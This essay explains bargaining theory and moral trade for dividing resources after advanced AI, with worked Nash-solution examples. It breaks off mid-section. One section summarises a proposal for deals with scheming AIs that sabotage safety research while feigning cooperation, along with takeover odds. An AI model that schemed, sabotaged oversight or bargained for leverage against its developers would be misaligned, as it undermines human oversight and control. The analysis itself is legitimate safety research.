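# Dividing the future by bargaining when some parties will not compromise

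## What it means to divide the future by bargaining

People and states disagree about what a very powerful AI should do and who should receive the resources it opens up. AI systems may also come to have aims that match nobody else's. In one family of proposals, the parties bargain for an arrangement that each prefers to having none, without deciding whose values are correct. The theory behind these proposals is older than the debate about AI and comes from economics, where its early subjects included wage talks and trade between nations.

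The problem arises even if alignment succeeds and an AI pursues the aims people intend for it. Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, warns that those aims may reflect the values of only some people. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) describes two camps racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, with the winner taking control of everything afterwards. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each camp values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. Tomasik suggests a settlement in which the welfarists remove the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and keep some of everything else. If both camps value this at about 60, which is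 an assumption, though a plausible one, both do better to stop racing and accept the settlement. Such a deal is a moral trade, an exchange that leaves parties with different moral views each better off by their own view.

The parties can be groups of people, but they can also be AIs or moral theories. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the human population and the AI population as the two parties, or, if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, humanity and the people who control the AI. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) model a morally uncertain person's decision as a bargain between rival moral theories. The mathematics is much the same in all these cases.

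Proposals also differ in what the parties divide. Some divide resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a possible future in which one group turns the Milky Way into its utopia while another takes the remaining reachable galaxies. Others divide influence over what a single AI aims at or does. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to list everyone with a stake in a situation, simulate the negotiation they would hold, and treat the result as the moral answer. Others give the parties votes in a procedure. In Parliamentarian CEV, delegates negotiate and vote on behalf of every person's idealised wishes.

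It matters which of these the parties are bargaining over. Galaxies are easy to divide, but the goals of a single AI are not, so the parties who share it may have to settle for a mixture of goals or a lottery over whose goals it gets. Voting protects only those who can block a decision. Forethought notes that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that a minority values highly but that it does not especially value itself. All of these schemes are proposals, and the evidence for and against them consists mostly of arguments, theorems and worked examples.

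### Utilities, outcomes and the fallback

Bargaining theory starts by representing each party's preferences with a utility, a number for each outcome, chosen so that the party judges a gamble only by its average utility. Someone with linear values gains as much from each further unit of land as from the last, so they find 50 units exactly as good as a coin toss between 100 units and nothing. Someone who values each further unit less than the last might prefer even 30 units for certain to the coin toss. The zero and scale of each party's utility are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a score of 80 for one party and 40 for another does not show that the first cares twice as much.

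The feasible outcomes are all the arrangements the parties could bring about, including lotteries, each described by the utility it gives each party. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot agree between the park and the cinema and toss a coin, which each of them values at the average of the two outings. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing.

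The disagreement point, or fallback, is the set of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs points out that any single party can bring about the fallback by refusing a deal, because a deal needs everyone's consent. So no party will accept less than its fallback utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that a party with little to gain from a deal is in a strong bargaining position.

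If wage talks fail, the fallback is whatever happens without a deal, such as a strike or a plant closure. A designer who builds bargaining into an AI has to specify the fallback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into the terms of machine learning, observes that designers usually leave it implicit. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the fallback in bargaining theory reflects what each party can do to the other as well as what each would have alone.

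### The Nash solution

Usually many points on the frontier beat the fallback for everybody, and the parties want different ones. The best-known rule for choosing among them comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Write u₁ and u₂ for the two parties' utilities and d₁ and d₂ for their fallbacks. Among the outcomes that leave neither party below its fallback, the Nash solution is the one that makes this product as large as possible:

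(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The product of the two parties' gains is zero if either gains nothing, so the rule tends to avoid lopsided deals. On a smooth frontier, it usually selects the deal where a small change would raise one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowered the other's.

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and showed that only this rule meets them. Kıbrıs lists four. The outcome must lie on the Pareto frontier. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides must get the same. Rewriting a party's utility on a different scale must not change the deal. And if the parties would settle on some outcome, and a few of the options they passed over then vanish, they should still settle on it. (Nash numbered only three conditions, because he had already built the freedom to rescale into his account of utility.)

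The proof begins by rescaling the utilities so that the fallback is at (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where the utilities sum to 2. In the larger set, symmetry and the Pareto condition together make (1, 1) the solution. Removing the infeasible options leaves (1, 1) available, so by the fourth condition it remains the solution.

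The third condition means that the two parties' gains cannot be compared, which newcomers often miss. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. This does not show that Bill did better than Jack, because the two scales have no common unit.

The fourth condition is the controversial one. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it in 1975 and got a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. An egalitarian rule equalises the gains themselves, so it has to assume that the parties' utilities are comparable. A utilitarian rule maximises the sum of utilities and needs no fallback, but as Kıbrıs explains, it can leave a party worse off than if it had walked away.

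Such a rule can also be read as either a description of how parties bargain or a prescription for how they should. Nash meant his as an account of what rational bargainers would do, though an arbitrator might use it as advice. Tomasik is mostly describing when he writes that bargains follow power, and he sees no way around it. The contractualist prompt is prescriptive. Proposals for AI shift rather easily between the two readings, but a prediction that the strong will get more is not by itself a reason to build an AI that gives them more.

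### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two parties with linear values have 100 units of some resource to share, and both get nothing without a deal, a fallback of (0, 0). If the first receives x and the second 100 − x, the product of their gains is x(100 − x). This product peaks at x = 50, so they split the resource evenly.

Now suppose that without a deal the first party would get 40 units and the second would still get nothing. The fallback is (40, 0), and the product becomes (x − 40)(100 − x), which peaks at x = 70. The first party keeps its 40 and the two split the other 60 equally, so the first gets 70 and the second 30. In general, as long as there is something to gain from a deal, x = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, so each unit added to a party's fallback gives it half a unit more in the deal.

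The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules also give 50–50 from the first fallback and 70–30 from the second, if both parties count their utility in units of the resource. The rules can give different divisions when utility is not linear in the resource. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* works through a case with a fallback of (0, 0) in which one agent's utility is linear and the other's is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the linear agent two thirds of the resource, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 62 per cent. That is a difference of about five units in a hundred, while moving the fallback made a difference of twenty.

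Larger gaps do occur. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, doubling the numbers on one side's utility scale raises the other side's share under the egalitarian rule from a half to two thirds, though what each side wants hasn't changed. So the choice of rule can matter about as much as the choice of fallback, and a proposal that specifies the rule but not the fallback is incomplete.

The square-root case also shows that the party with the flatter utility gets less. This is generally true of the Nash solution, and it gives each side a reason to exaggerate how much it values a larger share. In Kıbrıs's model, where negotiators choose which utility function to report, claiming linear values beats claiming a flatter curve, whatever the other side claims.

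A weighted version of the Nash solution can also include power directly, by raising each party's gain to an exponent representing its bargaining power. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 and a fallback of (0, 0), the 100 units again split 70 to 30. Nobody could tell from the split alone whether the first party got its extra 20 units because of a better fallback or a larger exponent.

In Tomasik's race, each side's fallback comes from its odds of winning. He gives the animal welfarists a 20 per cent chance and the deep ecologists 80 per cent, draws a curved frontier between them, and finds the Nash solution near 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists, so both do better than their odds. With even odds, the same frontier and rule would give about 61 and 63, so changing the odds alone nearly doubles the welfarists' result. Forethought makes the related point that power and the consequences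 of disagreement both shift over time, so the date of a bargain can affect its terms.

### What can go wrong

Values that leave nothing to trade can spoil such a bargain, and so can threats that move the fallback. If the two linear parties would otherwise toss a coin for all 100 units, each already expects 50, so the fallback lies on the frontier and no division improves on it for both. Nash assumed in 1950 that neither bargainer could affect the other's well-being without consent, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations where threats play a role. To see why a threat might help the party making it, suppose the first party has nothing of its own but can commit itself to leaving the second 40 units worse off than nothing. The fallback is then (0, −40), and the split is 70 to 30, as if the first party had owned 40 units. A party may make such a commitment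 only to win concessions, without wanting to carry it out. This is a strategic threat, and it is pointless against someone who reliably never gives in. Another party may want the harm for its own sake, which is a hostile preference, and refusing to give in does nothing to remove it. The Nash solution depends only on the feasible utilities and the fallback, not on the motive, so pleasure in another's suffering counts the same as any other pleasure. Kıbrıs calls this property welfarism and lists it among the standing criticisms of the theory.

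## Where the gains from moral trade come from

Two parties with linear values who would otherwise toss a coin for everything may have nothing to gain from a deal. Many other pairs have more to gain, because they want different things or care about the same things to different degrees. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) begins with two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Neither changes their views, but Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Paul gives up a small convenience to send several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her own effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

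People who are directly opposed on one issue can still trade if they agree about something else. In Ord's second example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both like. The trade can work even if they disagree about how effective the two campaigns are. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then values the two donations together the same as $500 for their own side, while the deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam. Both should accept if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

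Ord calls a moral trade pure if both sides think the result is morally better, and mixed if one side gains in some other way, as when someone pays a stranger to give up meat. Moral trade relies on moral disagreement, as Pelc points out in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), even though such disagreement usually looks like an obstacle to cooperation.

Two people who cannot split what they disagree about can still use a lottery or a side payment. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by working together on one project than by working separately on two. Each thinks joining the other's project is slightly less worthwhile than working alone on their own, so neither will simply join the other. Both might accept a coin toss to choose the shared project. Or the person whose project they choose could redirect some charitable giving to the other's favourite cause, which Ord finds usually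 works better than the coin toss.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Each friend has to trust the other to keep to the deal, though receipts or money in escrow can help. Each also has to trust that the other would not have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, and he may not know this, so a contract can't rule it out. The prospect of payment can also tempt people to behave worse. Someone who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that the gains from moral trade could match those from ordinary trade, but he sees some reason to think they could be large.

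### Different resources, places, times and risks

Ordinary trade works because people have different tastes, and some of those differences would survive in a very advanced civilisation. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives several examples. One group might want star systems with rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some people might care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, while others might not mind where their resources are. An impatient group could take resources now and leave more for a patient group later. Some risks would also remain, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, and the parties could pass these to whoever minds them least. Trade based on different expectations about the future might decline, because investors with superintelligent advisers would disagree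 less about what will happen.

Parties can gain from trade even if their values are linear, meaning that they value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. Tomasik imagines a race between one AI faction that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another that wants to fill it with flourishing minds. If both have linear values, Tomasik treats each as if it already owned a share of the universe equal to its chance of winning, and asks what they would exchange. The paperclip faction needs planets for the iron and carbon to make steel, and the other needs stars for the energy to run its simulations. Suppose planets make up 80 per cent of the total value for the first faction and stars make up 80 per cent for the second. An even chance of winning everything is worth 50 out of 100 to each, but if the first takes all the planets and the second takes all the stars, each gets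 80.

In Tomasik's account, the odds roughly reflect a side's power, including its money, political and cultural influence, technology and potential to grow. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a lot, so it should not settle early for little. He compares it to a start-up whose founders turn down a buyer in the hope of a better price. He notes that this can go wrong. Groupon refused $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

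Besides power, a party can gain leverage from being able to serve its rival's goal while pursuing its own. Tomasik also imagines a staple maximiser with half the power of its paperclip-maximising rival. If the two products are unrelated, the staple maximiser gets a third of the resources. But if paperclips can fit inside staples, while staples cannot fit inside paperclips, the staple maximiser can ask for more than a third and offer to fill its staples with paperclips in return.

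### Goods that serve two views at once

The filled staple is what Forethought calls a hybrid good, a use of resources that is good according to two different views. A more serious example involves hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom. They could divide the available worlds, or build a shared society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If each side thinks the shared society is 80 per cent as good as getting everything it wants, each side's expected value rises from 0.5 under a coin toss to 0.8.

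Hybrid goods often come from concessions that one side barely minds making and the other values highly. The deep ecologists in Tomasik's earlier example lose little when the insects go, and the animal welfarists gain a great deal. Tomasik also considers computer programs that suffer as they learn. Most factions might not mind this suffering, but people who want above all to reduce suffering could give up some of their stars and planets in return for a switch to programs that don't suffer but need slightly more resources. Forethought similarly suggests that if improving the lives of digital minds takes few enough resources, a minority that cares about them could offer an indifferent majority something in return for doing it.

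Two parties with linear values can at most double their value this way, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) points out. The best possible hybrid would use all the resources and be perfect by both views, so each side would go from 0.5 to 1. To multiply everybody's value by a hundred, a hybrid would have to be nearly ideal by a hundred views, and such a hybrid probably doesn't exist in most cases.

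### Insurance against losing everything

A party that needs only a little has a different reason to make a deal. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and has no use for the rest of the universe. In a race, she gets her copy only if she wins, and her odds of winning may be tiny. With a deal, she gets it as long as the deal holds. Both sides can gain even if only she dislikes risk, just as a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy when the insurer doesn't mind the risk.

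Suppose that A has linear values, while 1 per cent of the resources satisfies B completely. (Up to that point, B's utility rises in a straight line.) Each values total victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and without a deal a coin toss gives one of them everything. The fallback is then 0.5 for each. If B gets a share y of no more than 1 per cent, A's utility is 1 − y and B's is 100y, so the Nash solution maximises

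(0.5 − y) × (100y − 0.5)

This product rises until y = 0.01. Beyond that point, A would keep losing and B would gain nothing. So B gets 1 per cent, and A and B end up with utilities of 0.99 and 1, compared with 0.5 each from the coin toss. The split of resources is extremely uneven, but B gladly gives up an even chance at the whole universe for a hundredth of it. B would accept anything above half a per cent, since half a per cent is worth as much to it as the coin toss.

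If both parties have linear values and want different things from the same resources, neither gains by insuring against a loss, as Tomasik concedes in a footnote. An even split is worth 0.5 to each of them, the same as the coin toss. They could still gain from a split if the contest itself did damage. Tomasik gives the example of two equally matched bull seals that could split a harem of a hundred cows instead of fighting and getting hurt. If a race to build AI destroyed a tenth of what the winner would inherit, each party would expect 0.45 from racing, compared with 0.5 from an even split. That gain comes only from avoiding the damage, so there would be none if the race did no harm.

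### Why linear views may find little to trade

Hybrid goods could still let two linear views gain from trade, but Forethought doubts that this will happen often. Each view may value one very specific use of resources most, and a compromise that does moderately well on both may do no better than letting each side use its own share. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Forethought imagines two worshippers, Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters enormously but disagree about which deity to worship, and both think that nobody can worship two deities at once. Either of them would probably gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than from trading with the other, because Annie and Bob want the same resources for different uses.

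How much this matters depends on how common linear values become. Few people today have preferences about what happens to galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Forethought gives two reasons why linear values may spread. People may adopt them after long reflection with AI advisers. People who become enormously rich will also satisfy their limited wants, then spend on things they can never get enough of. These further wants needn't be altruistic. Someone might want to collect galaxies for their own sake, or to have ever more shrines to himself.

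If the correct moral view is linear and hard to combine with others, its fate depends largely on how many resources its supporters control before any trade. Forethought's rough guess, which is not derived from data, is that people with altruistic preferences are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of this sort, altruists would be about 1 per cent of the people with linear preferences, and other people would account for the remaining 99 per cent of the linear demand for resources.

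The guess also assumes that trade happens and that nobody carries out threats, since threats that are carried out could destroy much of the value that trade creates. Forethought is fairly optimistic that trade will happen, because superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and search for deals with almost no effort. How much those deals are worth would still depend on what the parties value.

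### Deals that have to come early

If part of the gain comes from uncertainty about who will win, that part disappears once everybody knows. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that it would be too late to make some agreements after humanity has had time to learn and reflect, just as it is too late to insure a house after lightning has struck it. People often recommend such a delay for momentous agreements.

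The main example is a deal between the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up enormously. Each country controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would be left with 1. Forethought assumes that each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each country 5,000. Guaranteeing each country 100 units would match the gamble for both and leave 9,800 units to bargain over.

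Almost all of this surplus comes from the assumed shape of the utility curve. If both countries had linear values, each would value the gamble at about 5,000 units and gain nothing from an even split. The example therefore strongly supports early deals between parties that mainly fear losing, but gives parties with linear values no reason to make one.

The surplus also depends on the odds. When one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the surplus falls to about 60 per cent of the total, and at 99 per cent it falls to about 9 per cent. Forethought derives a general argument against waiting from this. If both sides share an estimate of the odds and update it rationally, they can't expect it to drift in either direction. News may move the odds towards even or away from even, but a move away shrinks the surplus by more than an equal move towards even would enlarge it. On average, delay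 therefore reduces the surplus. The stronger side might want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it enough of today's larger surplus to make an early deal worthwhile.

This seems to conflict with Tomasik's advice that a small but growing movement should wait. If everyone can see that the movement will grow, its odds of eventually winning already reflect that growth, and its rivals should offer it good terms now. Waiting makes sense only if its rivals underestimate how much it will grow, or if they insist on terms based on its present size.

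Two parties can also trade across possible worlds. In another of Forethought's examples, each party will own 100 units if the total is large and 10 if it is small, with even odds. One party has linear values and the other is cautious. The cautious party promises 30 units in the large world in return for 8 in the small one. The linear party's average rises from 55 units to 66, and the guaranteed amount that the cautious party would value as highly as its uncertain holdings rises from 31.6 units to about 35.5.

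Even two parties with linear values can gain this way if they care about different worlds. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a moral theory will prove correct on which each unit of resources does a hundred times as much good. Ben values each unit equally whether or not the theory is correct. Each will own 50 units in either case. Ben sells Ava all his units in the world where the theory is correct for 6 of hers in the world where it isn't. The number of units he can expect to own rises from 50 to 50.4, while her expected impact nearly doubles, from 545 to about 1,040. With a partner no richer than herself, she could at most roughly double it. In a large market she could gain up to about tenfold, by moving everything she has into a world with a one-in-ten chance of coming about.

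Early deals are risky. Once the United States or China could take everything, no higher authority could make it keep its word. Forethought suggests that each side could keep enough power to punish small violations, or that both could build an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms, and is more hopeful than not that something would work. People might also sign away things they don't yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold them for very little. Forethought would consider capping how much of their future resources people can stake, and voiding deals that were clearly foolish when made. OscarD, a commenter in the forum discussion *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), worries that two powers that divide space between them could later fight or threaten each other. He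 would rather they jointly built one superintelligence that aimed at the good. That would remove the later conflict, but the two sides would have to agree on what the good is.

### Goods that many people value a little

The parties may also share some values despite disagreeing on others, and with enough parties even a weak shared value can produce very large gains. In an example from Forethought's work on moral public goods, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can use it for simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or for something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Their values are all linear, and each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations. Without an agreement, they all make copies. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million times as much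 of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off by their own values.

Forethought calls the happy civilisations a moral public good because everyone who values them benefits from their existence, even those who contributed nothing. If people have linear values and equal shares, everyone gains by switching from private goods to the shared one when the number of people exceeds the ratio of the private good's value to the shared good's value for each person. By the same arithmetic, two linear rivals who each value some shared good more than half as much as what they most want would do better to fund it than to toss a coin for everything. Annie and Bob might do this if they both cared enough about, say, relieving suffering. With a million parties, each could value the shared good far less and still gain by funding it, which is why Forethought favours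 spreading power widely.

In a larger example, ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each values copies of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good. If one person owned everything, they would spend $400 on their own comforts and the rest on copies. Ten billion people acting separately would spend $4 trillion on comforts and $96 trillion on copies. If they cooperated, they would instead spend $1 trillion on comforts and $99 trillion on the shared good.

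Getting them to act together is difficult because each person would rather keep copying themselves while the others pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses. If it needs only 90 per cent of them, each person can hope that enough others will sign. Someone might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought has not found a voluntary scheme that solves this, and for now it prefers governments that can tax people. It also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which people treat their own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. Free riding would then make no sense, because anyone who kept their money would have to expect the similar minds to keep theirs. But this works only for people who accept that reasoning.

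The result also depends on assumptions about people's preferences that may be wrong. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes regardless of how much good it does, and such people would not give more because everyone else joined in. If each person needs only a fixed amount to satisfy their private wants, a single owner may spend more on the shared good than a large population would, because only one person's wants have to be met first. A widely shared goal can also be a bad one. Forethought mentions that people might pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively.

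### Deals with misaligned AIs

The same reasoning applies when one party is an AI with aims its developers did not intend. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AIs that secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate, but are too weak to have much chance of taking over. Such an AI also has reason to expect that a more capable successor, perhaps with different aims, will soon replace it. Its prospects without a deal are therefore poor, and humans could offer it something better.

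Redwood Research proposes a deal in which the AI reveals that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research and reports any security holes it knows about. In return, the developer gives money to a foundation whose trustees look after the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The deal would be cheap if the AI has satiable values, for example if it cares mainly about its own well-being.

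An AI with linear values might accept too, because it and the humans have a common rival in the more powerful AI that may come later. Suppose, for illustration, that without a deal humans have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control, the early AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking it, and its successor has the rest. If the early AI's help raised the human chance to 80 per cent, humans could promise it a twentieth of the future. The AI would then expect 4 per cent of the future instead of 0.5 per cent, and humans would expect 76 per cent instead of 60. Both gain, even with linear values, because their gains come out of the successor's expected share. A powerful AI with a good chance of taking over would be much harder to satisfy, and might demand a large part of the future or ignore the offer.

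Redwood Research sees credibility as the main obstacle. An AI is not a legal person and cannot sue a company that breaks its promise, so it will discount whatever humans offer. Humans can offer more to compensate, but an implausibly generous offer may look like a trick. Keeping promises to today's models and setting up the foundation before anyone needs it would both help.

Redwood Research also adds the condition that the AI must not want people to do things they find deeply abhorrent, though it does not have to be satiable. If an AI wants a galaxy of paperclips, people can decide whether its help is worth the resources, but a deal with an AI that wants suffering would require them to create it. Redwood Research guesses that most misaligned AIs would have aims that have little to do with human values, not aims directly opposed to them, so the amount of resources they want would usually be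 the larger problem.

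## How uncompromising values remove the room for a deal

A party is uncompromising if its values leave little or nothing it would accept in exchange for giving ground. This can happen in five ways. A party with linear values never has enough, and it wants full compensation for every unit it gives up. One with an all-or-nothing demand sees no value in a partial share. One with lexical values ranks one consideration above any amount of another. One with a hostile preference wants others to fare badly, so an AI that wants suffering would be a bad partner even if it asked for very little. Finally, a party may refuse on principle to bargain over something, even if it would like the result. Real movements often combine several of these, but each affects the set of possible deals differently.

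### All-or-nothing demands

Of these values, linear ones reduce the room for a deal the least, because a linear party still finds any share worth having. A party with an all-or-nothing demand values the whole at 1 and anything less at 0. For example, two groups might each insist on sole control over the goals of a single AI. Any division of control between them is worth (0, 0). Each group wants only outright victory, which gives payoffs of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the frontier shrinks to lotteries between those two outcomes.

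A single uncompromising party is enough to remove the room for a deal. Tomasik's egoist, who needs only a tiny part of the universe for one immortal copy of herself, could easily strike a deal with a rival who has linear values. But if getting only 99 per cent of the universe is worth nothing to her rival, he can offer her at most a chance of winning, and all the gains from insurance disappear.

Two all-or-nothing parties have the same straight-line frontier, measured in utility, as two linear parties. If both sides get zero utility without a deal, the Nash solution therefore picks the midpoint in either case. Linear parties can reach it by taking 50 units each for certain, but all-or-nothing parties can reach it only by a coin toss. The loser of the toss gets nothing, so it has no reason of its own to keep the agreement.

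### Absolute demands that are cheap to meet

An absolute demand does not have to be a demand for everything. Suppose one party must have a fraction t of the resources and values anything less at zero, while the other has linear values. If the deal meets the demand with probability q, the linear party expects 1 − tq, and from a zero fallback the Nash solution maximises

q × (1 − tq)

When t is at most a half, this product is largest when q is 1, so the rigid party is certain to get what it demands. For example, a party that insists on a single mountain gets it, with little loss to the other party. When t is 0.8, the product is largest when q is 0.625, and when t is 1, it is largest when q is a half. If the fallback is a coin toss for everything, the Nash solution meets the demand with certainty only when t is at most a third.

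The room for a deal depends on how much the other party gives up, which may be far more than the resources involved. A demand that nobody anywhere create a certain kind of mind uses no land or energy, and a party that never wanted such minds loses nothing by accepting it. But a party that wanted to fill galaxies with them could lose almost everything.

### Lexical values and the failure of continuity

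Lexical values work like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only when the earlier ones tie. A party might care first about whether a shrine survives, and only then about how many of the 100 units it owns. No number of units would persuade it to accept even the smallest risk to the shrine.

Uncompromising values break continuity, one of the assumptions behind numerical utility, also called the Archimedean axiom. Given a best, a middle and a worst outcome, continuity requires that a gamble between the best and the worst beats the middle one if the chance of the worst is small enough. Marginal Revolution's *The Archimedean axiom* (2011) explains that, under this assumption, you will accept a very small chance of a very bad outcome for some reward.

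The shrine party will never risk the shrine for more units. Its best outcome is an intact shrine and 10 units, its middle one is an intact shrine and no units, and its worst is a ruined shrine. If it scored these outcomes 1, 0.999 and 0, it would risk the shrine for 10 units whenever the chance of ruin was below one in a thousand. Other scores only change the size of the acceptable risk, because the best outcome must score higher than the middle one, and a small enough risk always lowers the expected score by less than that difference. So no single set of numbers can represent the party's preferences. *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty* (Blume et al.) mentions the complaint that theorists may have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way.

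Hausner's 1954 theorem covers preferences that need not satisfy continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which applies the theorem to machine learning, explains that one can still compare gambles by expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers. For the shrine party, the list is the chance that the shrine survives, followed by the expected number of units. The Nash solution multiplies one party's gain by the other's, which requires each gain to be a single number, so it is undefined here until somebody supplies a substitute.

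To test the possible substitutes, suppose the shrine stands on 10 of the 100 units. The other party has linear values and no interest in the shrine. Without a deal, the shrine falls and nobody gets any units.

The simplest substitute is a large but finite weight. For example, the shrine party could score the shrine at 1,000 and each unit at 1. If it gets the shrine and x units, the other party gets 90 − x, and the product of their scores is (90 − x)(1,000 + x). This falls as x rises from zero, so the shrine party gets the shrine and nothing else. But the shrine party would now give up the shrine for enough units. It would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk to the shrine in return for slightly more than one unit. If there were a million units to share, a rival who badly wanted the ground under the shrine could get it by offering slightly over a thousand. A weight that seems overwhelming today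 might therefore be trivial when there are galaxies to divide.

An infinite weight on the shrine avoids this. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* represents such preferences with the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitely large numbers. No finite number of units then makes up for any ordinary risk to the shrine. Products still make sense, and the deal is the same, with the shrine for one party and 90 units for the other. But *On the Foundations of Game Theory* proves that with such utilities, even a finite game between two directly opposed players may have no equilibrium, and a player may have no strategy that secures the best guaranteed result. That is a problem if the fallback is meant to be found by working out how a contest between the parties would go.

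A third approach doesn't use utility numbers. In 1992, Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson redefined the Nash solution in terms of objections. A party objects to a deal by proposing another outcome that it prefers even at some risk that talks break down. The objection fails if the other party would run the same risk to keep the original deal, and the solution is a deal to which every objection fails. This definition can still pick out a deal when preferences are lexical. In this case, it picks the same deal. The shrine party can't make a credible objection, because any risk of breakdown would endanger the shrine.

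Perhaps surprisingly, under all three substitutes the party that refuses to compromise gives up all 90 of the other units in this case, because it fears breakdown so much. If the shrine would survive without a deal, that party has nothing to fear, and the two parties split the 90 units evenly. If both parties rank sole possession of the same shrine first, the result is again a lottery, and neither will accept any number of units in exchange for even slightly worse odds of winning the shrine.

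A party with lexical values will also give up any amount of what it ranks second for the slightest gain in what it ranks first. Suppose that without a deal the shrine has an even chance of surviving and the shrine party owns 50 units. The party would give up all 50 to raise that chance to 51 per cent, or even to 50.1 per cent. If the other party has to give up anything to improve the odds, it will want to offer as small an improvement as possible, but it has no best offer because there is no smallest improvement.

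### Hostile preferences and refusals on principle

A hostile party counts its rival's loss as a gain in itself, whereas ordinary self-interested parties gain from each other's losses only because they want the same things. Suppose one party has linear values, and the other dislikes each unit its rival gets as much as it likes each unit of its own. If the rival gets x of the 100 units, the hostile party's utility is (100 − x) − x. With a zero fallback, the Nash solution gives the rival 25 units instead of 50. If the hostile party cares only about how little its rival has, no deal is possible, because anything that makes the rival better off makes the hostile party worse off.

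A party may also enjoy doing harm. In the earlier example, a party that could commit to leaving the other 40 units worse off than nothing got 70 of the 100 units, although it had no wish to carry out the threat. If it would enjoy the harm as much as owning 20 units, its fallback rises from 0 to 20, and the Nash solution gives it 80. The Nash solution therefore gives more to a sincere sadist than to someone making only a strategic threat. A deal is still possible here because the victim can offer the sadist more than the harm is worth to it. If the sadist valued the harm at more than 100 units, offering all 100 would not prevent it.

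A party that refuses to bargain on principle objects to the exchange itself, and may wish no one harm. It might accept a border that a court imposed, or one that its opponent conceded as a matter of right, but reject the same border in exchange for a payment. Ordinary bargaining theory assigns utilities to outcomes regardless of how the parties reach them. To include this party, one has to treat "the border, in return for money" as a different outcome from "the border", with a lower utility. A larger payment may then make the offer worse for that party.

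### Pretending to be uncompromising

Someone who would accept a modest deal may gain by appearing unwilling to. In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a more risk-averse bargainer gets a worse deal than a less risk-averse one would against the same opponent.

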